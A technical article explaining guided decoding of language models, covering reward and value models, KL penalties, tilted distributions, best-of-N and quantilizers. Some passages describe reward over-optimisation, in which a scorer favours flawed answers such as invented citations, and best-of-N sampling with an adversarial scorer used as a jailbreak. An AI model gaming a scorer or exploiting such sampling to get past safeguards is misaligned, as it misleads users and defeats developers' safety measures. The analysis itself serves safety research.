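# Controlled decoding and tree search in language models: how they work and what they mean for safety

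## How a language model's output is chosen

A language model outputs probabilities for what might come next in a text, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce the text. Guided decoding, or controlled decoding, is a family of methods for steering a language model during this procedure without retraining it. These methods add a scorer, which is a second model or a program that gives a number to a complete or partial answer, so that decoding can favour answers with high numbers. The language model being steered is called the base model, and it may or may not have had safety training beforehand.

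*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists fewer factual errors, safer answers and better reasoning among the reported gains from these methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query, often use methods related to best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

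### Tokens and plain sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder picks one, appends it, and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

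$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This example assumes that only five tokens can follow the prompt "The soup tastes". The table gives invented model probabilities for these tokens, then the probabilities that some common decoding rules would use. Values are rounded, so a column may not sum exactly to 1.

| Next token | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Greedy |
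|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1 |
| salty | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 |
| like | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0 |
| awful | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws from the model's own column, so it yields "good" half the time and "purple" once in fifty. Temperature sharpens or flattens that column before the draw. The model's raw output is a score *s(v)* for each token *v*, and the decoder converts scores to probabilities with

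$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/T)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 this gives the model's own probabilities. Lower values concentrate them on the favourites and higher values spread them out. Top-p sampling cuts off the tail instead: it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales them, and draws from those. Here "good", "salty" and "like" together reach 0.90, so "awful" and "purple" drop out.

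Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It tends to produce repetitive, predictable text, and it can miss answers that are more probable as a whole. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.50 and "salty" 0.25. If no token after "good" has a probability above 0.3, the greedy path has a probability of at most 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15. If a full stop after "salty" has a probability of 0.9, that path has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Greedy decoding misses this more probable path because it chooses "good" over "salty" at the first step.

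*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) suggests viewing decoding as two steps, in which the decoder chooses a distribution over tokens and then picks a token from it. Each column of the table shows one such distribution. All of them depend only on the model's own probabilities, so the decoder needs a scorer to take account of whether the sentence is true, polite or safe.

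### Reward models, value models and process reward models

Quality is hard to express as a formula, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow and expensive. Comparing two answers is much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the name, the caveat or the greater length decided it.

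A reward model turns a large set of such labels into a number *r(x, y)* for any answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95 per cent chance. To build the scorer, developers typically take a language model, replace its next-token output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula.

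Because only differences between scores matter, adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. A reward model of this kind can rank answers to the same prompt, but a rule such as "block anything below zero" would need separate calibration.

The reward model is also only an approximation of the true reward, the quality that people actually want. The basic formula assumes that all annotators share one scale, but as Liu and colleagues stress, annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. These errors do little harm when selection is mild, but under strong selection they can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. For some tasks, developers can avoid learned preferences by having a program run the tests on a piece of code or compare a final answer in arithmetic with the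 known one.

A reward model scores finished answers, and many decoding methods need a number much earlier, when only a fragment exists. Simply running the reward model on the fragment is risky. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) traces bad outputs in reward-guided search to inaccurate rewards for partial sequences. A value model does the job properly, at least in principle. It predicts the reward that the finished answer will receive, on average, if the base model carries on from the fragment. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call it a prefix scorer. In symbols, with *z* for the continuation that the base model *p* supplies,

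$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\, r(x, y_{\le t}\, z) \,\right]$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the base model completes "The president of South Africa is" with the right name seven times in ten, the value of that fragment is 0.7. If the next token is "Jacob", the value drops to nearly zero, although the sentence is still unfinished. Unlike reward, value depends on the base model, so a muddled opening has a higher value if the base model often recovers from it.

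Process reward models, which developers mostly use for mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, evaluate whether each step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from value models, which estimate the chance of future success. The two can score the same step differently. For example, an arithmetic slip is an incorrect step, but it has a high value if a later slip cancels it. A valid algebraic rewriting has a low value if it leads the base model into a dead end.

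In practice, the distinction between judging a step's soundness and estimating its value is unclear because of how training labels are made. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so a common shortcut is to let a model continue several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right final answer, which estimates value. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, using an F1 score that balances catching errors against passing correct work. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples with shortcut labels averaged 40.1 out of 100, while one trained on 264,000 examples with human labels averaged 56.5. But the shortcut scorer did slightly better at picking the best of eight complete solutions, with 65.9 per cent correct against 64.9. That gap is small, but it would fit with shortcut labels tracking outcomes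 more than soundness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes that some papers define process reward models as value functions, so readers cannot tell from the name alone what a given scorer measures.

### Measuring how far steering moves the output

Steering of any kind shifts the distribution of outputs away from the base model's. The standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *q* for the steered distribution and *p* for the base model's,

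$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the steered system from the unsteered one is an average over answers drawn from the steered system. Each answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with steering to its probability without. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

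For the soup prompt, lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves the next-token distribution by about 0.14 nats. Greedy choice moves it by log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it doubles the probability of "good" from a half to one. A scorer that forced "purple" every time would move it by log 50, about 3.9 nats. The measure is large when the new distribution favors outputs that are improbable under the base model. It is not a true distance, since swapping *q* and *p* gives a different number.

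Small shifts also add up, because the divergence for a complete answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A divergence of 0.14 nats at every token would come to 28 nats over a 200-token answer. Mudgal and colleagues confined their comparisons to values below 10, because steered models beyond that point showed significant signs of overfitting to the scorer. Researchers therefore compare methods by how much reward each achieves at a given KL divergence. The tilted distribution achieves the highest expected reward for a given KL divergence. It multiplies each answer's base probability by the exponential of its scaled reward and then renormalises.

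### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

Developers can use the same reward model during training or when generating answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of alignment training, they sample answers, score them, and update the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The trained model can then generate answers by plain sampling. In guided decoding, the weights stay fixed and the scorer is used to steer the output on every query. Mudgal and colleagues call these approaches "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on", respectively.

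In the soup example, if the scorer gives rude remarks low scores, training would lower the 0.08 probability that the model assigns to "awful". Guided decoding leaves that probability unchanged and makes the decoder skip the token, so anyone who runs the same weights with plain sampling will still get "awful" with probability 0.08.

Developers can combine alignment training with guided decoding, and many base models have already been through alignment training. However, ordinary alignment training assumes plain sampling. *InfAlign* (2024) adjusts the reward during training to suit the decoder that will be used later, and reports gains of up to 3–8 per cent in how often the result beats the base model. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining in other ways, such as rewriting the prompt or adding vectors to the model's internal activations. These methods alter what the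 model computes, whereas guided decoding works on the probabilities and texts that come out.

Guided decoding has the practical advantage of requiring no further training of the base model, although someone still has to obtain a scorer. It can also work without access to the model's weights, an advantage that *PITA* (2025) emphasises. Choosing among finished answers requires only their text, while reweighting tokens requires access to the next-token probabilities.

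Operators can also adjust how strongly controlled decoding steers a model. In the token-level method of Mudgal and colleagues, one number sets the scorer's weight, and setting it to zero restores the base model's behaviour. When the steering is done through training instead, changing its strength ordinarily requires another training run. Some decoding methods exist mainly to avoid this retraining. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes one, decoding-time realignment, that imitates models trained at various strengths without training each of them. Operators can change the objective just as easily. They might use a strict safety scorer for a children's product and a different scorer for a medical reference tool, both on the same base model, or use a weighted sum of two scorers.

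Guided decoding adds computation and delay to every query, whereas training is done once. With sixteen candidates of 500 tokens each, the system generates and scores 8,000 tokens to deliver 500. Running the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but takes more memory, and the user still sees nothing until the candidates are finished and scored. *From Outcomes to Processes* describes the delay and memory use as prohibitive for a large number of candidates. Scoring shorter pieces lets text appear sooner but requires calling the scorer more often. Tree search explores several continuations before committing to one, which *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) says adds significant computational overhead.

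| Where the scorer acts | What it scores | What the decoder does with the score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | N finished answers, usually with a reward model | Returns the highest-scoring one (best-of-N) | N full answers; no text until all are ready |
| Block | Several short continuations, usually with a value model | Keeps the best and continues from it | Several candidates per block; a delay of one block |
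| Token | Possible next tokens, with a value model | Raises or lowers their probabilities, then samples | Scorer runs at every token |
| Tree of partial answers | Competing branches, with a value or process reward model | Extends promising branches, drops or revisits others | Many branches that never reach the user |

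## The distribution that guided decoding aims for

Best-of-N, token-level control and tree search use a scorer at different points, but researchers can compare them all with the same target, the tilted distribution. Sampling exactly from this distribution usually takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate it.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

A decoder that cared only about expected reward would return the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a perfect reward model would not prevent it. Asked repeatedly for a poem, the system would keep producing the same best poem. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model *p*:

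$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The number λ is the strength of the steering. At strength 4, each nat of divergence costs a quarter of a unit of reward. The distribution that maximises *J* is the tilted distribution,

$$q_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

There is a short proof, which appears in Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Multiply *J* by λ and collect both terms under one sum:

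$$\lambda J(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{q(y \mid x)} = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\lambda)$$

The second step holds because the numerator equals *Z* times the tilted probability. Since log *Z* does not depend on *q*, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, the tilted distribution uniquely maximizes *J*. Any other decoder falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/λ times its divergence from the tilted distribution. No distribution with the same divergence from the base model as the tilted distribution can have a higher expected reward, because its *J* would then exceed the maximum.

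Tilting changes the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. At strength 4, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, tilting leaves it at zero, however high its reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same objective, with the starting model as *p*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes two common training methods as different ways to reach this optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches it by repeatedly sampling, scoring and updating. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the optimum to remove the explicit reward model and trains on the model's own log-probabilities. Perfect training and perfect guided decoding would therefore produce the same distribution of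 answers, given the same starting model, reward and strength.

In practice, training only approaches this target. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that represents it exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the mathematical result as only suggestive of what happens in real training runs, where an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

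### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the tilting formula as Bayes' rule. The base model's distribution is the prior, and the reward is evidence about which answers are acceptable. If rewards are never positive, then $e^{\lambda r}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that an answer is acceptable. The tilted distribution is then the posterior over the base model's answers given that they are acceptable, and *Z* is the probability that a plain sample is acceptable. Any reward with an upper limit can be made non-positive by subtracting a constant from every score, which leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

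For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a reply is inoffensive. The base model gives a blunt reply with probability 0.9 and a courteous one with probability 0.1, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. At strength 1, multiplying each reply's two probabilities gives 0.18 and 0.08, so the blunt reply still appears 69 per cent of the time. At strength 2, the classifier's probabilities are squared before multiplying, which gives 0.036 and 0.064, so the courteous reply appears 64 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule would require the same squaring if two independent classifiers had given the same probabilities, so raising the strength amounts to counting one classifier's output several times.

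This reading is literally true only when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Reward models trained on human preferences give scores with no fixed zero, so in their case "acceptable" is a convenient label that doesn't correspond to a definite threshold.

For absolute requirements, such as never producing a curse word, Korbak and colleagues suggest multiplying the base probability by 0 for forbidden texts and 1 for all others. This removes the forbidden texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Exponential tilting at a finite strength only makes forbidden texts less likely, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a soft constraint. If harmful answers have a reward of −1 and all others 0, tilting at strength $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of each harmful answer, relative to the harmless ones, by $e^{-\lambda}$. A base model that produces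 harmful answers 10 per cent of the time would still produce them about 0.2 per cent of the time at strength 4, even with a perfect scorer and exact sampling.

The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A system can fail because its reward describes the wrong behaviour, or because its decoder or training run approximates the right target badly. Korbak and colleagues classify training with a KL penalty as variational inference, which looks for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior. Decoding methods correspond to sampling-based inference, and the simplest discards an unacceptable answer and samples another.

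### From whole answers to next tokens

To generate text, a decoder needs the target in the form of next-token probabilities. For a fragment of an answer, let *W* be the average exponentiated reward when the base model completes it:

$$W(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\, e^{\lambda r(x,\, y_{\le t} z)} \,\right]$$

The target's total probability for answers that begin with this fragment is the sum of $p\,e^{\lambda r}/Z$ over all its completions. That sum equals the fragment's base probability times *W*/*Z*. Dividing by the same expression for the fragment without its last token gives

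$$q_\lambda(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{W(x, y_{\le t})}{W(x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder multiplies each token's base probability by its *W*, rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples the next token. This identity involves no approximation, so a decoder with exact values of *W* would reproduce the tilted distribution over whole answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on it in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

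The soft value of a fragment puts *W* back on the scale of rewards:

$$S(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log W(x, y_{\le t})$$

Exact tilting multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{\lambda S}$, where *S* is the soft value. The token-level method of Mudgal and colleagues multiplies it by $e^{\lambda V}$, where *V* is the value model's expected reward. The soft value averages rewards after exponentiating them, which gives more weight to the best continuations. According to *Soft Policy Optimization*, the soft value approaches the mean reward at very low strength and the highest available reward at very high strength. The two values are equal when every continuation earns the same reward.

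### Soft value and expected reward compared

Suppose an answer begins with token A or token B, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, the reward for the base model's continuation is 1 or 0 with equal probability. After B, the reward is always 0.6. The strength is 4.

The average exponentiated reward after A is (e⁴ + 1)/2, or about 27.8, and after B it is e^2.4, or about 11.0. Exact tilting therefore picks A with probability 27.8/(27.8 + 11.0), or about 72 per cent. Control by expected reward instead weights A by e² and B by e^2.4, so it picks A about 40 per cent of the time.

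| | Exact tilting | Control by expected reward | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.83 | 0.50 | – |
| Value of B | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean reward if steering continues | 0.87 | 0.75 | – |
| Mean reward if steering stops after the first token | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Exact tilting favours A because a steered decoder can usually get the reward of 1 from there. At the next choice it takes the good branch about 98 per cent of the time, and the mean reward is 0.87. But if steering stops after the first token, the base model makes the next choice and takes the good branch only half the time. The mean reward is then 0.53, lower than with no steering.

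The soft value thus assumes that later steering will work. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for future KL divergence, that any decoder can obtain from that point. The expected reward *V* instead assumes that the base model will finish the answer alone. Mudgal and colleagues proved that weighting by $e^{\lambda V}$ is optimal for a token-level objective built on that assumption, and noted that this objective is more restrictive than the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method is therefore right for steering a single token, but a decoder that applies it at every token undervalues fragments from which later steering could still increase the reward a lot.

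At each token, the decoder divides by a normaliser to make the probabilities sum to 1. Zhang's 2026 paper shows that token-level control by expected reward reproduces the whole-answer target if and only if the product of these normalisers is the same for every answer. In the example, the normaliser for the second choice is about 3.8 after A and 1 after B, when rewards are measured relative to their expected value at that point. The odds of A are therefore about 3.8 times as high in the target as under control by expected reward.

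Zhou and colleagues built a more extreme example. Going left always earns 0.1. After going right, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As the strength rises, control by expected reward always goes left and earns 0.1, while exact tilting goes right and then takes the rare branch that earns 1. They also argue that control by expected reward can drift further from the base model than exact tilting does when the base model rarely goes left. They give the drift for exact tilting as log(1/*p*), where *p* is the base model's probability of going right, but this counts only the first choice. Forcing the rare branch adds another log 20, or about 3 nats, so the claim holds only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

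Zhou and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models on mathematics problems. "Accuracy" is the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer.

| Base model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, expected reward | Accuracy, soft value | KL, expected reward | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school word problems | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
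| Llama 3, competition problems | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, school word problems | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1, competition problems | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The soft value improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points over expected reward, but it at least halved the divergence. Some of the difference may come from training, because the soft-value method also gathers fresh data from the steered model, whereas the original controlled decoding learns from a fixed dataset.

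The formulas may explain why the divergence differs so much. When an answer is simply right or wrong, both values depend only on the chance *s* that the base model will finish correctly, and *W* equals 1 − *s* + *s*e^λ. At strength 10, the usual setting for the soft-value method in these experiments, *W* is almost proportional to *s*, so exact tilting roughly doubles the odds of one token over another if it is twice as likely to lead to success. Control by expected reward changes the odds a lot when success is likely and very little when it is unlikely. If one token leads to success for certain and another half the time, it multiplies the odds of the first by e⁵, or about 148. If the chances are 4 and 2 per cent, it multiplies them by only 1.2.

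A scorer that learns the whole distribution of rewards, as theirs does, lets the operator change the strength without retraining. A scorer trained to output the soft value directly would work for only one strength, because the soft value depends on λ.

Exact tilting needs one correction when the model uses external tools. Suppose that after A, a random process outside the model determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Tilting the distribution over whole transcripts would make the reward of 1 more likely, but a decoder can't change the probabilities of an outside process. As Zhang explains, the correct calculation leaves the tool's probabilities alone and averages the soft values over its possible results. The value of A is then 0.5, and the decoder should choose A only 40 per cent of the time, less often than it would with the uncorrected *W*.

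### What exact sampling costs

The tilted distribution is easy to write down, but computing *Z* requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible answers of 200 tokens. Working token by token does not avoid the problem, because each *W* is an average over all continuations. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that sampling even one token exactly takes too much computation to be practical.

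Rejection sampling avoids computing the sum. The decoder draws a complete answer from the base model and accepts it with probability $e^{\lambda (r - r_{\max})}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Otherwise it discards the answer and starts again. The accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly, but the decoder may have to draw a very large number of answers before it accepts one.

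Rohatgi and colleagues measure how much sampling this takes with the sequence-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. A high coefficient means poor coverage, because the base model rarely produces some answers that are much more likely under the target. In the A/B example, the answer that goes through A and earns 1 has a probability of 0.70 under the target and 0.25 under the base model. The coefficient is therefore about 2.8, and rejection sampling needs about that many complete answers on average to accept one.

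With exact values of *W*, the decoder can reject single tokens instead. It proposes tokens from the base model, accepting each with a probability proportional to its *W*, until it accepts one. The computation per token then depends on the action-level coverage coefficient, the largest such ratio for any single step. In the example, the ratios along the best path are 1.43 for choosing A and 1.96 for the good branch, so this coefficient is 1.96. The product of the two ratios is the sequence-level figure of 2.8.

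Because the ratios multiply along an answer, rejecting whole answers quickly comes to require far more sampling than rejecting individual tokens as answers get longer. If every token of a 200-token answer is 1.1 times as probable under the target as under the base model, the whole answer is about 190 million times as probable. Rejecting whole answers would then take on the order of 190 million complete drafts, while rejecting tokens would take roughly 220 token proposals, plus the calls to the scorer.

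*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the base model writes random bits and the only acceptable string is all zeros. For a string of length *D*, rejecting whole strings takes $2^D D$ calls to the model on average, while rejecting individual tokens with a perfect checker takes 2*D*. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. Token-level rejection needs fewer calls because the checker can judge unfinished strings. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that sees only the rewards of complete answers needs a number of evaluations proportional to the sequence-level coefficient.

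The checker in Botta and colleagues' analysis reports only whether a fragment can still lead to an acceptable answer. This is enough to find an acceptable answer, but it does not generally reproduce the target. Suppose the base model writes two random bits, and at least one must be 0. The acceptable strings are 00, 01 and 10, and the target gives each a probability of one third. A decoder with the yes-or-no checker accepts either first bit, since both can lead to an acceptable string. After a 1 it must write 0, so it produces 10 half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The exact *W* would correct this, because it reflects that a first bit of 0 has twice as many acceptable completions as a first bit of 1.

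Exact values usually take too much computation to find. Botta and colleagues show that even when a finished string is easy to check and the base model gives every string some probability, finding a single acceptable string can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. A decoder could estimate *W* by letting the base model complete each fragment many times, but if the only good completion has a probability of one in a million, it would need about a million attempts to produce it once. Practical decoders therefore rely on learned value models, whose errors can build up over a long answer, or choose among a limited number of complete answers.

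## Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N, the simplest guided decoder, has only one setting, the number of answers N. It draws N complete answers independently from the base model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution that results. Let *F(y)* be the probability that a base-model answer scores no higher than *y*, and *F⁻(y)* the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-N returns *y* with probability

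$$p_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

One of their examples has three possible answers, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. At N = 4, best-of-N returns the worst answer only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. It returns the middle answer with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 0.648, and the best with the remaining 0.344. Only the order of the scores matters, so these probabilities would be the same whether the best answer outscored the others by a hundred points or a hundredth of a point.

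### Divergence and win rate

The calculation is simpler when the base model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in N draws. Replace each score with its percentile rank *u*, the fraction of base-model answers that score lower. Under the base model, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N uniform draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u*. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor:

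$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 16 this comes to about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact for every model. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, while the true divergence is 0.45. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence in that example cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

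They also proved that the formula is off by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer, so it is accurate when N²δ is far below 1. At N = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if δ is below about 1 in 48,000. This condition holds easily for long essays but not for short factual replies. When they tested prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Papers that relied on it overstated how far best-of-N diverges from the base model, and so understated its reward for a given divergence.

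The win rate is the chance that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model. Without ties, each of the N + 1 answers (the N candidates and the fresh one) is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer wins with probability N/(N+1), or 94 per cent at N = 16. Ties can only lower this figure. Because the scores come from the reward model, the win rate measures how well best-of-N does by that model's scores, and true reward can still fall as N grows.

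### The factor-of-N ceiling

Best-of-N can return an answer only if the base model produces it. An answer with base probability *p* appears N*p* times on average in N draws, so the chance that it appears at all is at most N*p*, and so is the chance that best-of-N returns it. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the ratio of an answer's best-of-N probability to its base probability as a sum of N terms. Each term is a product of *F*s and *F⁻*s and so is at most 1, which gives the same bound.

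This ceiling holds for every scorer, however bad, and for categories of answers as well as single ones. If the base model reveals a password in one answer in a million, best-of-16 reveals it in at most 16 in a million. The ceiling also applies to good answers, so best-of-16 will almost never find a proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts.

For common values of N, though, the ceiling is too high to protect much against a scorer's mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's answers has a serious flaw, such as an invented citation, and the reward model ranks these answers above all others. Best-of-N then returns a flawed answer whenever the candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

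| N | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Chance of returning the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 63.2% |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the win rate by less than 6 points but makes the flaw about 40 times as common. The KL divergence is a poor warning sign of this, because it averages over all answers and grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

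Flaws in answers that the scorer ranks lower become rarer instead. The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is below 1 for every answer under about the 83rd percentile at N = 16, and under about the 99.3rd at N = 1,000. Strong selection therefore removes most flaws that the scorer penalises even slightly, and makes flaws in the very top-ranked answers more common.

An operator can estimate this factor for a particular answer without knowing its probability. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the operator need only draw fresh answers from the base model and count how many score lower. If an answer outscores 95 per cent of them, best-of-16 has made it about 7.4 times as likely.

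Attackers can also benefit from sampling many replies. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who samples 1,000 replies and keeps the most harmful one has a 63 per cent chance of success. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-N with an adversarial reward can be an effective jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule designed around a ceiling of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the rule as an alternative to maximising expected utility. A maximiser whose only goal was to make money on the stock market might crash the market, because its utility function gave no weight to crashes. An agent that follows Taylor's rule, called a quantilizer, instead picks at random from the top fraction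 *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take.

With a language model as the base distribution, a quantilizer gives each answer in the top fraction *q* a probability of *p(y)/q* and every other answer zero. If an answer straddles the cut-off, it gets only part of its share. Let *c(y)* be the harm that an answer does, which is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{p(y)}{q}\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{\text{all } y} p(y)\, c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

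A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base model, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof does not use the scorer, so the bound holds even if the highest-scoring answers are the most harmful, and nobody has to define *c* in advance. *When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) explains that a quantilizer with *q* = 1 simply imitates the base distribution, while full optimisation has no such guarantee.

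Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among rules with this guarantee. To meet the bound for every possible kind of harm, a rule must meet it when only one answer is harmful, so it can't give any answer more than 1/*q* times its base probability. A rule gets the highest expected score under that limit by giving the top-scoring answers their maximum probability, as a quantilizer does. Best-of-N stays within the same limit with 1/*q* = N, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N scores at least as well on average.

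The guarantee is useful only if the base model's expected harm is low. If 1 per cent of base answers are dangerous and the scorer ranks them all at the top, a 0.1-quantilizer produces a dangerous answer 10 per cent of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer does so every time. Both results are within the bound. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In that case, the base distribution may be acceptable only because its large harms and large benefits cancel, and the guarantee limits the harms without preserving the benefits.

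MIRI also reports a weakness with repeated decisions. The ceiling applies to each selection, so the factors multiply when harm depends on a particular sequence of choices. An assistant that applies best-of-16 to each of five messages can make a particular five-message sequence up to 16⁵, or about a million, times as likely. Applying best-of-16 once to complete five-message transcripts would limit the factor to 16, but this is impossible when a user replies between messages.

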